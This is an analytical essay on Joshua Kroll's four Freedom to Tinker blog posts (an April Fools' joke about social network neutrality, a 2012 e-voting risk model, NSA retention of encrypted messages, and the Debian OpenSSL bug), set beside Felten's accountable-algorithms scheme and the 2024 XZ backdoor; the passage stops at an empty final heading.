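# Joshua Kroll's posts on Freedom to Tinker and their relation to his work on accountable algorithms

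## Kroll, the blog and the four posts

Joshua A. Kroll is a computer scientist who studies how people can check and govern the decisions that computers make about them. He finished his doctorate at Princeton University in 2015, then was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, before joining the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. Brookings, which has published him as a guest author, lists him as an assistant professor of computer science there. His best-known work, the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), is about how to make automated decisions open to checking. Some years earlier, as a graduate student, he wrote four posts for Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog on technology and public policy.

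Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, started Freedom to Tinker in 2002. He later explained that the name referred to people's freedom to look inside the devices they own, talk about them, repair them and change them. Other writers joined over the years, and it became a group blog. A redesign around September 2008 reflected this by giving each author a page, and the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) became the official host, according to the blog's welcome notice. It now appears as the CITP Blog, and the centre's faculty, students and friends write for it. Kroll contributed as a student.

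Kroll's author page has four entries. In order of publication they are:

1. *The Next Step towards an Open Internet*, 1 April 2011, with no co-author. Kroll calls for a federal agency to regulate friendship on Facebook. It is an April Fools' joke.
2. *Which States have the Highest Risk of an E-Voting Meltdown?*, 27 September 2012, with Ian Davey, Alex Halderman and Ed Felten. The four authors argue that better voting technology would do most good in states where weak safeguards coincide with votes that could swing the presidency.
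3. *Is the NSA keeping your encrypted traffic forever?*, mid-September 2013, with no co-author. Kroll argues that the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, seem to protect Americans' encrypted messages less than their unencrypted ones.
4. *The Debian OpenSSL Bug: Backdoor or Security Accident?*, the week of 16 September 2013, with no co-author. Kroll argues that open development failed to prevent a grave flaw in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, but let people work out afterwards how it had happened.

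The last two posts can be dated from the posts around them. In Freedom to Tinker's listing, the NSA post comes directly after a piece Felten wrote in the week following the newspaper revelations of 5 September 2013 about the NSA and encryption, and before Felten's "Software Transparency", dated Monday 16 September. Kroll opens the Debian post by referring to what Felten had written "on Monday". He therefore wrote two of his four posts within a couple of weeks, when everybody on the blog was writing about the NSA. He wrote all four before receiving his doctorate, the last about two years before.

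None of the four posts is devoted to automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a visa. Kroll co-wrote a later post on that subject, which appeared on the legal blog Balkinization on 31 March 2016. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) previewed, for a conference at Yale Law School, the argument that computers were taking over decisions from vote counting to credit approval, and that methods for governing human decision-makers did not carry over well to computers. On Freedom to Tinker, Felten, not Kroll, wrote about accountable algorithms.

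### The open-internet post

The first of the four posts needs some care, because anyone who sees only its opening will take it for a policy proposal. Network neutrality is the principle that a company carrying internet traffic should not block some sites or favour others. On 21 December 2010 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, adopted its Open Internet Order, which Verizon and MetroPCS then challenged in court, as the Congressional Research Service (2010) recounted. The FCC set out three basic rules in it. One obliged broadband providers to disclose how they managed their networks, another forbade blocking, and the third forbade unreasonable discrimination between kinds of traffic. (The challenge eventually succeeded: a federal appeals court threw out the blocking and discrimination rules, as the CITP Blog reported.)

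Kroll treats the order as incomplete. He writes that broadband companies are not the only threat to an open internet, so regulators must now protect "social network neutrality". His first arguments sound almost serious: Facebook has something close to a monopoly, more than 2.5 million websites have integrated with it, people ask their friends questions they once put to a search engine, and the network sends so many visitors to other sites that it can make or break a business. The hints that he is joking, such as the aside that everybody in Brazil "uses Friendster or something", are easy to miss. He then shifts his complaint from the company to its users, observing that friends are biased and that no regulation makes them supply a balanced set of viewpoints.

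Kroll therefore proposes a Federal Friendship Commission. Users could appeal to it when somebody turned down their friend request, and it would make social networks give equal time for replies to any biased wall post. As lighter alternatives, he suggests requiring everybody to have friends of many races, religions and political persuasions, or creating a right to sue over breaches of the "duty to friend". He also warns of "The Tyranny of The Farmville", a reference to a farming game then popular on Facebook, and suggests that the Justice Department use its antitrust powers against micro-blogging.

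The joke is that the post applies the usual argument for network neutrality to friendship. A telephone company should not prefer one caller to another, but a friend is expected to prefer some people to others. One reader wrote "You got me!" and another admitted to reading four paragraphs before recognizing the joke. The blog still lists the post under its network neutrality tag, between a piece on a Supreme Court case and one on an FCC rulemaking, and the short excerpt there doesn't show that it is a joke.

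By July, someone had proposed social network neutrality in earnest. Riggs (2011), in *Silly Young Person Wants "Social Network Neutrality"*, a short item for the libertarian magazine Reason, made fun of Jake Levine, an entrepreneur in residence at the company betaworks. Levine had asked what would happen if Facebook or Twitter decided that photos from Instagram, then an independent service, were too confusing for users to see. He was worried about platforms shutting out competitors, which is unrelated to a duty to friend but close to the serious half of Kroll's post. This similarity suggests that Kroll's premises were sounder than his joke needed them to be.

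None of this reliably shows Kroll's position on regulation. He may have been teasing people who see a gatekeeper everywhere and want a commission for each one, or people who feared that the FCC would never stop at broadband. The text fits both readings equally well. Given what he went on to study, it is curious that the only individual in the four posts who contests a decision about himself or herself is appealing a refused friend request, a decision made by another human being.

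### Felten's posts on accountable algorithms

Felten brought the phrase "accountable algorithms" to Freedom to Tinker in two posts on 12 and 13 September 2012, a fortnight before the voting post. He was responding to Zuckerman (2012), *TSA Pre-Check, Fairness and Opaque Algorithms*. Zuckerman described finding himself in a fast lane run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens American air passengers, and getting through in under thirty seconds. He wrote that it felt great, and also like cheating. Felten called the concern about fairness worth pondering, but set it aside and took up Zuckerman's call for more openness about how the TSA picks people for extra searches.

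Felten wrote in *Accountable Algorithms* that openness means two separate things. An algorithm is transparent if the public knows what it is. Its execution is accountable if the public can check that officials carried it out correctly in a particular case. If the algorithm involves no chance and all its inputs are public, transparency is enough to make it accountable, because anyone can run the algorithm and compare the results. It is not enough when the algorithm uses randomness or inputs that officials have good reason to keep secret. For example, an airport's rule might be to search 5% of passengers at random, plus everyone on a secret "searchlist". Knowing this rule is not enough for a passenger who is pulled aside to tell whether the rule selected her or an officer did.

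In *Accountable Algorithms: An Example*, Felten addresses the random part with two tools. The first is a cryptographic commitment, a published value that fixes a secret so that its owner cannot change it later without detection. Felten compares it to a sealed envelope in public view. The second is a public selection function S, which takes a key and a name and returns yes or no. For a randomly chosen key, S returns yes for a random-looking 5% of names.

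Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it. Officials then roll dice in public to produce a second number, Q. The sum K = R + Q is the key for the day. When a passenger with the name N arrives, the TSA computes S(K, N), announces the result and searches the passenger if it is yes. At the end of the day, the TSA opens the commitment to reveal R. Anyone can then add R to Q, compute S(K, N) for their own name and compare the result with the one announced at the checkpoint. If the two differ, the passenger can prove the cheating to everyone else, since anyone can repeat the calculation. The TSA commits to R before the dice are rolled, so it cannot choose R to target somebody it dislikes. Passengers cannot work out the key in advance because R stays secret until the end of the day.

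Felten only sketched a method for the searchlist, in a reply to a reader. The TSA would commit to the list using a Merkle tree, which reduces a long list to one short number and lets the list's owner reveal a single entry without the rest. A passenger could then confirm whether her name was on the list to which the TSA had committed. Felten wanted the full scheme to let the passenger verify her search without learning whether the list or the dice had caused it.

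Brad Ediger, commenting under the first post, objected that a traveler could find out whether she was on the list by flying often. He was right. Someone who is not on the list has a 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, chance of being searched on each of three separate days, so a traveler searched on all three of her trips is almost certainly on it. Felten conceded the point. He replied that officers could make the pattern harder to detect by not searching people on the list every time, but only by letting some of them through.

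Another reader pointed out that a terrorist group could send one John Smith through to test the result and then a second with the contraband. Felten agreed that "name" had to mean a unique identifier outside the passenger's control, and that repeat trips on one day needed their own rule, perhaps an automatic search. Several people asked why the traveller could not roll a die at the checkpoint. Felten answered that a die would work for this problem, but he wanted a method that applied to a much broader class of problems and required nothing of travellers who did not care to check.

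The scheme is also more likely to expose unjustified searches than improper exemptions. A passenger whom officers search without cause has good reason to check the result that evening. A friend whom the officers wave through despite a "yes" result has no reason to check, and a stranger could do so only by knowing the friend's identifier. This gap matters because Zuckerman was uneasy about people who get through too easily, though an auditor with the day's full records could close it. Felten's method also tests only whether officials followed their rule, not whether 5% is a sensible figure or whether the right people are on the list.

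Airports were a convenient example, but Felten told a reader that electronic voting had first got him thinking about the accountability problem. In the first post, he gave the post-election audit (a check of reported totals against other records, usually paper ballots, after voting ends) as another process that the public should be able to verify. Kroll was working with him on voting risk that same month. This suggests a connection, but it does not show that Kroll contributed to Felten's two posts or took his own later ideas from them.

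### Accountability and software transparency

Felten's test is whether a sceptical member of the public can verify an output after the fact. Full accountability means that affected people or an overseer can also establish how a decision was made, test it against the rules and hold someone responsible. Another commenter, John David Galt, focused on holding someone responsible. He wrote that travellers cannot sue or arrest TSA officers, so proof that the officers departed from their own rule would change nothing. That is too strong, since public proof of cheating can embarrass an agency into better behaviour. But Galt was right that the method is limited, because cryptography can only provide the evidence and someone else has to impose the penalty.

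In *Software Transparency*, the September 2013 post that Kroll took up in his Debian piece, Felten also broadened the meaning of transparency beyond whether the public knows the algorithm. Software transparency is the openness of both a program's source code and the process by which people write, discuss and change it, including the list of known defects and the developers' emails to one another. It does not require a permissive licence, so a company could publish all of this and still forbid anyone to modify the code or pass it on.

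A program can be transparent in this sense while the decisions that officials attribute to it remain unaccountable. Suppose the TSA published its selection program and all of its programmers' emails about it. A passenger pulled aside by officers could read the code and confirm that it picks one traveller in twenty at random. She still could not tell whether the officers had run that program on her, had run it and ignored the result, or had chosen her because of how she looked.

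## What open source code can and cannot show

Felten's "Software Transparency", on the CITP Blog, addressed a different worry. After the newspaper revelations about the NSA, many people suspected that their software contained backdoors, which are weaknesses put into a system on purpose so that somebody can get in later. Felten argued that anyone who doubts that a vendor can refuse a request for a backdoor has to look for one, and needs transparent software to do it.

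He was careful not to overstate what this would achieve. Openness lets people find holes, but someone still has to look for them. Open-source programmers like to quote "Linus's Law", which says that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow. Felten answered that there may not be enough eyeballs. Searching for holes is what economists call a public good. Everyone who uses the program benefits, including people who leave the searching to others, so too few people may do it. Even a thorough search of the source code isn't enough, because a computer runs machine code that another program produces from the source, and it is very hard to be sure that the two match.

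Felten's example of a hole that went unnoticed was in Debian's random number generator. Kroll took up the case in his reply.

### How Debian's random numbers failed

Cryptography depends on secrets that nobody can guess, and a computer that follows fixed instructions is bad at producing them. Programmers therefore use a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long stream of bits that looks random. In Kroll's notation, the generator F turns a seed s into a stream F(s). Nobody can predict F(s) without knowing s, but the same seed always gives the same stream, so anyone who guesses s can reproduce all of it.

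The seed is harder to guess when it has more entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The programmer Russ Cox (2008) explained entropy with coins in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, while a flip of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has about 0.8. A seed equally likely to be any of N values has log₂ N bits, so each extra bit doubles an attacker's work.

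OpenSSL is a free cryptography library that many web servers use. It mixes unpredictable data from the computer into an "entropy pool" and uses the pool to generate random numbers. *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) recounts that in April 2006 a Debian user reported warnings about this part of the library from Valgrind, a tool that checks running programs for memory errors. OpenSSL was reading memory before writing anything to it. That is usually a mistake, but OpenSSL's developers did it deliberately because they thought the memory's existing contents might add some unpredictability and could do no harm.

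Kurt Roeckx, a Debian maintainer, traced the warnings to two lines of code. On 1 May 2006 he asked OpenSSL's development mailing list about removing them, and said he had no idea how this would affect the generator. Within hours someone with an OpenSSL address replied, "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them." Roeckx commented out both lines, so that the computer would ignore them.

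The two lines were identical but were in different functions. One was in the function that returns random numbers, where it mixed in the old contents of the memory that the function was about to fill. OpenSSL could do without that line. The other was in RAND_add, the function that adds data to the pool, including the good random data that the operating system supplies. Without its line, RAND_add discarded everything it received but still raised OpenSSL's running estimate of the entropy in the pool, as Cox showed. An empty pool could therefore pass the check that should have stopped the generator.

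The only input that still varied was the program's process ID, the number the operating system uses to identify a running program. OpenSSL mixed it in whenever the program asked for random numbers. There were only 32,767 possible process IDs, so there were only 32,767 effective seeds.

The seed had 32,767 possible values, or about 15 bits of entropy. An attacker who tests 1,000 seeds a second gets through all of them in about 33 seconds. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and searching them at the same speed would take some 10²⁸ years. In practice the attacker's list was longer, because the keys also depended on the type of processor and the presence of a certain file. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues counted 294,912 possible keys of each size in *When Private Keys are Public* (2009), which would take about five minutes to test at that speed. Generating those keys took hours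 to days, but an attacker had to do it only once and could then look up any victim's public key in the list.

Kroll's account of the code is broadly right but slightly inaccurate. He writes that the two lines were responsible for almost all of the unpredictable data. According to Cox's analysis, removing just one of them caused all the damage, and Edge (2008) came to the same conclusion in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*. The difference matters because the harmless line helps explain the mistake. OpenSSL's developers had already marked it as one that people could switch off when using Purify, a tool similar to Valgrind, and this made the other line look equally dispensable.

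### Keys that a patch could not repair

The first faulty version entered Debian on 17 September 2006, and the project announced the problem almost twenty months later, on 13 May 2008. In the announcement, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) advised users to upgrade and then recreate every key that the faulty versions had made. The patch fixed the generator, so new keys were safe, but the old keys were still on the list of keys an attacker could try.

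The problem also affected computers that had never run Debian. People who use SSH, a system for secure remote access, often store a public key on the server instead of logging in with a password. Edge pointed out that if a user had made that key on a Debian laptop, an attacker could work out the matching private key and get into the account, no matter how secure the server's own software was. Even a strong key of one type, DSA, became unsafe once its owner had used it to sign something on an affected machine.

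Server operators were slow to replace the weak keys. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers daily and found 751 with weak keys. Their survey began four days after the announcement, and 30% of the servers that were vulnerable then were still vulnerable almost six months later. In 24 cases a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for a website's key, issued a new certificate for the same weak key. In 2013, the year of Kroll's post, 31,111 SSH servers still had Debian's weak keys, according to Heninger's *Random number generation done wrong* (2017).

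### Public, but unnoticed

Kroll wrote that the flaw got in and stayed in even though everything happened in public. He blamed the noise of an open project, which kept the people who would easily have seen the danger from paying attention, and a design that hid the effect of the change from a casual observer. He still thought openness was worth having, because it let people look back years later and work out the cause, which he called "engineering error and not deliberate sabotage".

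The discussion was public, but Roeckx never sent OpenSSL the actual change for approval, and Edge thought it probably wasn't clear that he was asking on Debian's behalf. Ben Laurie of OpenSSL's core team later said that the development list was the wrong place to ask, but OpenSSL's documentation didn't list the address he preferred. One of Cox's readers added that the reply to Roeckx could have meant a temporary change for debugging, and Cox admitted he had missed that reading. Noise explains only part of the failure, because someone who should have known the answer did pay attention, if only briefly, and gave bad advice. Cox thought that showing an OpenSSL developer the old and new code side by side would probably have exposed the mistake.

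Kroll's point about the design is stronger. The output changed with the process ID, and Cox believed that people would have noticed a constant output much sooner. Each stream looked perfectly random by itself. The fault appeared only when someone compared separate runs of the program, and Cox could not think of a plausible test that would have caught it. A reader later suggested generating 100,000 keys and analysing them. That would have worked with a fresh run for each key on one machine, because only 32,767 different keys were possible and some would have repeated.

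Repeated keys brought the flaw to light. Luciano Bello, who reported it, said in a Debian chat that he had found it by accident when he needed a lot of prime numbers. Staff at GitHub, a code-sharing site, noticed apparently unrelated users with the same keys. In *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024), a former employee of the hosting company Engine Yard described coming across the problem by chance in March 2008. A flaw can also remain unfixed after someone finds it. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), another blogger recalled finding the flaw nearly a year before the announcement and not reporting it.

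Bello and GitHub's staff started from the program's output, which they could also have done with a closed program. Open code helped afterwards, when people wanted to know why the keys repeated. This supports Kroll's claim about diagnosis. It gives weaker support to his claim that transparent software is more secure, for which he offers only that "lots of people agree". A reader of Schneier (2008), *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux*, argued the reverse, that Debian's people could not have broken the source code if they had not had it. But this is an objection to letting people modify and redistribute code, which software transparency in Felten's sense does not require.

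### Error or sabotage

Several readers objected to Kroll's conclusion that the bug was a mistake. One, signing as "DubtIsHealty", agreed that openness helps people find the cause of a bug, but asked what evidence Kroll had that this one was innocent. The commenter argued that someone who works hard to gain a project's trust and then removes a vital piece of code on a thin pretext is behaving as a saboteur would. Charles Darke suggested, in what he admitted was a tinfoil-hat theory, that a shadowy organisation might be behind Roeckx's later promotion.

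Roeckx later became Secretary of the Debian Project, and Kroll had taken this promotion as a sign that he was a real and trustworthy person, not a false identity made up by the NSA. Kroll added that Debian demands significant effort from anyone who wants to reach its inner circle, and that a cascade of failures, not just this one change, produced the disaster. Another reader pointed out that many people had signed Roeckx's personal encryption keys both in the mid-2000s and in 2012, and that anyone who signed both had met him at least twice. This is good evidence that Roeckx is who he says he is, but weaker evidence about his intent, since a real person with a good reputation can also plant a backdoor.

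The public record contains better evidence against sabotage, which Kroll didn't use. A user had complained about the warnings before Roeckx changed anything, so he did not invent the reason for the change. A commenter under Kroll's post had run into the same warning in 2003 or 2004 and had worked out that the lines should stay. Roeckx then asked OpenSSL's developers about the exact lines and admitted that he did not know how they affected the random number generator. A saboteur would have risked being stopped by asking, because the developers could have told him to keep the lines.

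The flaw would also have made a poor backdoor for a spy agency, because anyone who discovered it could use it. In *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015) compared it with Dual EC, a standard random number generator that the NSA allegedly rigged so that only the holder of a secret value could predict its output. They saw no reason to think the Debian change was deliberate.

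Yet they also rated the flaw highly as hypothetical sabotage, because it was hard to detect, needed only one developer and was easy to pass off as an accident. Schneier had written in 2008 that reducing a generator's entropy was once the NSA's favourite way of weakening commercial cryptography. A careful saboteur could therefore have left much the same public record as an honest maintainer. The record shows which lines changed, when, under whose name and for what stated reason, but readers have to infer the motive. Earlier in his post Kroll says only that a deliberate backdoor "seems unlikely", and the evidence supports that wording better than his unqualified conclusion at the end.

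### The XZ backdoor

In 2024 an open source project turned out to have the kind of contributor that Kroll's critics had imagined. The project was XZ Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems and long maintained by a volunteer, Lasse Collin. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan took it over. Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and went on doing useful work. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over the project. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and issued a release in March 2023.

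On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the backdoor to the public repository, hidden in files that looked like samples for testing compression. The script that activated it was only in the packaged release, which Jia Tan published the next day. On Debian and some other systems, the backdoor attached itself to the program that handles SSH logins and let the attacker run commands without logging in.

In January 2024, Jia Tan would have passed most of Kroll's test of character, having done real work for a long time, been accepted by the project and been promoted. It would have been more useful to check who had met Jia Tan in person, as the commenter did with Roeckx, because Cox's timeline shows Jia Tan dealing with the project only online. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, 2026) reports that nobody has identified the person or group behind the name.

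Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, the tool whose warnings had annoyed Debian's users in 2006. This time the backdoor was causing them. Jia Tan had published a sham fix and then altered the hidden code to make the errors stop. Freund announced his discovery on 29 March, five weeks after the release, when few distributions had adopted that release outside test versions.

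Those five weeks count against transparency. Most of the malicious code was in a public repository, and nobody found it by reading. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) attributes its discovery partly to luck. The paper also explains that the extra script did not arouse suspicion because release packages normally differ somewhat from the repository. This resembles Felten's problem with machine code, because the code people could review was not quite the code their computers would run. A defender of openness could reply that the attacker needed the least transparent step in the process. Arch Linux, another distribution, closed that gap for itself by building XZ directly from the repository.

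The open source code helped Freund a great deal once he was suspicious. He could compare the release with the repository and find the line that was only in the release. He could also see that whoever committed the hidden code had spent weeks discussing "fixes" for its symptoms, and he concluded that this person was more likely a culprit than the victim of a hacked computer. With a closed program, he would have had far less evidence to explain the half-second delay.

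The public record is therefore better at exposing sabotage than at ruling it out. Nobody disguises a program as test data by accident, but a bad edit can be a mistake or a trick. Part of the XZ case is still in doubt for this reason. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed a small speed improvement on which the backdoor later depended. Cox noted that the account returned in 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the compromised version, and that Hans Jansen otherwise does not exist on the internet. Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 code changes and 307 mailing-list messages and still could not tell whether the speed improvement was genuine or part of the attack.

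## Voting machines and encrypted messages

The Debian and XZ programmers left public records that other people used to work out what had gone wrong. A voting machine may leave no record except its own total. In the September 2012 post on voting risk, Kroll and colleagues ask whether anyone can detect it when something goes wrong in electronic voting, and whether anyone can fix it.

A paperless machine does badly on both. It keeps votes only in its memory, so if its software credits a vote to the wrong candidate, officials have nothing to check the total against, and a recount gives the same wrong number. Sometimes officials can detect a problem but not fix it. If the machine reports 510 votes in a precinct where 500 people signed in, something is wrong, but nobody can tell which votes to remove.

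Paper ballots help only if somebody checks them. In a post-election audit, officials typically count only a sample of the ballots by hand. If their count disagrees with the machine's, they can count the rest. The sample has to be big enough to catch errors. If machines in 5% of a large state's precincts miscounted, an audit of 20 randomly chosen precincts would miss every bad one about 36% of the time, and an audit of 60 would miss them all about 5% of the time. Parts of Pennsylvania, a swing state in 2012, could not run such an audit. Common Cause warned in a press release, *New study* (2012), that most of the state voted on machines that gave voters no record they could verify.

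### How the model ranked the states

The four authors wanted to know where a fault could do the most damage. They defined a "meltdown" as equipment problems in one state that change who wins the presidency. A court had found New Jersey's electronic machines inadequate, but Barack Obama led the polls there by 14 points, so a fault was unlikely to change the state's result. The race in Virginia was much closer, and its machines were so easy to modify that they could be made to run Pac-Man.

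One reader objected that his own computer could play Pac-Man and was no less reliable for it. Another replied that if people can make a machine play a game, they can also make it miscount. The second reader was right, because a machine can work perfectly in ordinary use and still be easy to attack. Park's *The Right to Vote Securely* describes how participants at Voting Village, a hacking event, broke into every voting device in the room in 2019 and made some of them show a cartoon cat. Park notes that an attacker could use some of the same techniques to alter a count secretly.

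The model began with data on every county in the United States. Much of it came from Verified Voting's *Counting Votes 2012* (2012), a survey of the states' readiness produced with Common Cause and Rutgers School of Law. Kroll and his co-authors looked at which machines each county used and whether there were paper records. They distinguished paper that voters mark themselves from paper that a machine prints, which voters may not check. They also considered officials' plans for machine failures and their procedures for guarding and tracking ballots and electronic media and for auditing the results.

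From this they calculated a risk score for each state and weighted it by the number of registered voters. They then combined it with vote power, their Princeton colleague Sam Wang's measure of how much one vote in a state can affect the presidential result. Vote power depends on the state's electoral votes and the latest polls. They scaled the results so that the state with the highest risk scored 100. The post's map and top-ten list changed as new polls came in.

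The post does not give the formula. It describes the weighted risk as a probability per voter, but Kroll later told a reader that Florida's many registered voters had raised its score. Multiplying the risk per voter, the number of voters and the vote power would fit both statements. The following example does this for two imaginary states with invented numbers.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
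| Risk per voter (higher is worse) | 2 | 8 |
| Registered voters, in millions | 5 | 5 |
| Vote power | 60 | 6 |
| Product | 600 | 240 |
| Scaled score | 100 | 40 |

State A has much safer machines but ranks higher, because each of its votes is ten times as likely to matter. This is the argument for concentrating on what the authors call "hot spots". Cutting State A's risk by one point takes 300 off its product, while the same cut in State B takes off only 30. Improving State A's machines may cost far more, since the easy improvements are probably already in place, but the model has no data on cost.

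The scaling can also mislead. If State A halves its risk, its product falls to 300, but it still ranks first and scores 100. State B's score doubles to 80, although nothing there has changed. Changes in the polls can also reorder the list. In the original example, State B would come first if State A's vote power dropped from 60 to 20. Wang updated his predictions four times a day, while Park found that some voting machines were still in use after twenty years. The list is therefore more useful for deciding where to send observers next month than where to buy machines.

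### What readers objected to

Jerry Smith could not see why Florida was on the list, since it used paper ballots and a post-election audit. Kroll replied that the only bad thing in the data on Florida was its audit procedures, which *Counting Votes 2012* had graded "Needs Improvement". The rest of its score came from its high vote power and many registered voters. Common Cause reported in its own release on Florida that the state had substantially upgraded its voting practices but still had shortcomings.

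Another reader thought Florida's recount law was the real problem. He said a new law allowed a recount in a presidential race only if the candidates finished within half a percentage point of each other, or about 42,000 votes at the 2008 turnout. If so, a fault that moved 100,000 votes in a close race might prevent a recount, although one that moved 10,000 might lead to one. A strong audit would catch the larger fault, so the "Needs Improvement" grade was more serious than Kroll made it sound.

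Luther Weeks found it strange that Connecticut scored 6 while New Jersey and Massachusetts scored 0. Massachusetts used the same ballot scanners as Connecticut but did not audit the results, and he believed that New Jersey's machines were paperless. Kroll did not reply to him, but vote power probably explains the difference. New Jersey scored 0 because it was very unlikely to decide the presidency, even if its machines were unsafe. The same machines could still produce the wrong result in a close race for governor, and the score would not reflect that risk.

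Ohio is a real example of the pattern in the invented case. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Ready Are States for the 2012 Election?* (2012) reported that *Counting Votes 2012* listed it among the five best-prepared states. Yet it was fourth in the post's table when one reader looked, and a display error on the map made it appear first. An Ohio poll captain commented that voters there could check their choices on a printed tape, and that he believed the state required random checks against the tape afterwards. The ranking was reasonable as a measure of how much a fault would matter. But the post's title is a question about which states have the highest risk of a meltdown, so readers could easily conclude that Ohio ran its elections badly.

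The authors acknowledged that the model did not fully account for differences in the chance that a fault or an attack in a central tallying system would affect many votes. This is a serious gap, because one bad tally can do more harm than many faulty machines in separate precincts. They also noted that the model ignored shortages of polling places, machines and ballots, which stop people from voting. They were still working on county-level results and on other races, such as those for the Senate.

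### Why 2012 was not a test

The 2012 election could not show whether the model was right. Obama won by 332 electoral votes to 206, so a fault in any single state, even California with its 55 votes, could not have changed who became president. The authors had also called a very close election highly improbable. They gave only relative scores, so a state scoring 100 might have had a one in a thousand or a one in a million chance of a meltdown.

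A closer election would not have settled the matter either. If nobody found a problem in a state with paperless machines, there might have been no problem, or it might have been impossible to detect. Researchers could compare the states' risk scores with the malfunctions the states reported over many elections, but states with good audits would find more of their own mistakes and look worse.

Paperless voting has become much rarer since then. Park traces its spread to the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which Congress passed after George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes. The law was meant to replace unreliable punch cards, but it led many places to buy touchscreen machines that were less secure. In 2012 sixteen states still used machines without a paper record. By 2020, according to Park, most states that had used fully electronic machines had replaced them or added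 a method with a paper trail. Some old machines remained in limited use, often with printers attached. Audits had also become more common, and a growing minority of states required them by law.

### How long the NSA could keep a message

A right to a recount is of little use if there are no paper records to count. In Kroll's NSA post of September 2013, a rule about deleting Americans' messages also seemed to depend on a technical detail, whether the sender had encrypted them.

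Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allowed US agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. They also collected some Americans' messages, for example when an American wrote to a target or when the NSA was wrong about someone's location. The law therefore required minimization procedures, the rules on when the NSA must delete or redact the information about Americans that it collects this way. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) quotes the legal definition, under which the procedures must limit the collection and keeping of such information as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. The agencies wrote the detailed rules, and the court reviewed them.

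Kroll worked from a leaked document, the NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2013). It defined a domestic communication as one whose sender and intended recipients were all believed to be in the United States. The NSA had to destroy such a message promptly after recognising it as domestic, but could keep one that contained significant foreign intelligence, evidence of a crime or information about a threat of serious harm. It could also keep messages containing information about security vulnerabilities or "technical data base information", meaning material that the NSA kept for purposes such as breaking codes.

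Under that last exception, unencrypted messages could normally be kept for up to five years, while encrypted ones had no fixed limit. According to the procedures, cryptanalysis, or code-breaking, required "retention of all communications that are enciphered" for as long as the material was "subject to, or of use in, cryptanalysis".

Kroll saw two ways to read this. On the narrow reading, NSA researchers could keep encrypted material while they learned how to break a particular system, even if it turned out to be an American's. On the broad reading, the NSA could keep any encrypted domestic message it happened to collect. Kroll noted that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considered the broad reading more natural. Techdirt's article *NSA* had already given the broad reading in June 2013.

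The broad reading better describes what the text permitted. The word "all" is hard to reconcile with keeping a few research samples. The opening words, "In the context of a cryptanalytic effort", favour the narrow reading, but an agency trying to break every code it meets is always engaged in such an effort. The NSA may not have stored everything the text allowed.

Kroll also left out the safeguard that all four exceptions applied only if the NSA's director determined in writing that a message met one of them. The procedures did not explicitly require the director to consider each message separately, so a director might have claimed the power to approve a whole class of encrypted messages at once. Even so, keeping encrypted messages was less automatic than Kroll's summary suggests.

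He did not discuss messages between an American and someone abroad, though his argument was stronger for them. The procedures classed these messages as foreign communications and used the same wording about encryption, but did not require a decision from the director.

### Could encryption reduce protection?

Kroll concluded that people who encrypted their messages might make them more available to the NSA, if the agency could keep encrypted messages for longer and could decrypt many of them. He suggested on the CITP Blog that the agency could keep a record of someone reading his post over an encrypted connection for longer than a record of the same person reading a silly BuzzFeed list over an unencrypted one. He still didn't advise readers to stop using encryption, because nobody outside the agency knew which methods it could break.

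A commenter called BanFrenchRoast replied that keeping a message longer does not make it easier to read. He pointed out that some messages from Germany's Enigma machine in the Second World War remained unbroken. This is a good objection to Kroll's claim that encryption "improves the NSA's ability to retain and read your traffic", because the NSA can retain a message without being able to read it.

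An example with invented numbers shows when each of them would be right. Suppose the NSA deletes 90% of unencrypted domestic messages before anybody reads them, leaving each a 10% chance of being read. Suppose also that it keeps every encrypted message and reads all those it can decrypt. Encryption then halves the risk of being read if the NSA can decrypt 5% of encrypted messages, but quadruples it if the NSA can decrypt 40%. The sender is worse off only when the NSA can decrypt a larger share of encrypted messages than it would have read of unencrypted ones. Kroll made his claim conditional on the NSA being able to decrypt "a substantial fraction", but he had no figure for it.

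Someone who recorded messages protected by Debian's weak keys in 2007 could have read many of them after the flaw became public in 2008. An agency that can keep messages indefinitely can wait for a mistake like that, or for faster computers. BanFrenchRoast's objection therefore limits Kroll's practical claim but not his legal one. The rules gave encrypted messages less protection, even if the encryption itself usually protected them better than the rules would have.

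Another reader worried about the words "reasonably believed to contain secret meaning", which came with the encryption exception. The reader argued that the NSA could use them to keep all mail, since people can hide messages inside innocent-looking ones. That goes too far, because the possibility of a hidden message doesn't make it reasonable to believe one is there, though the NSA would have been the first to judge what was reasonable.

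### The rules after 2013

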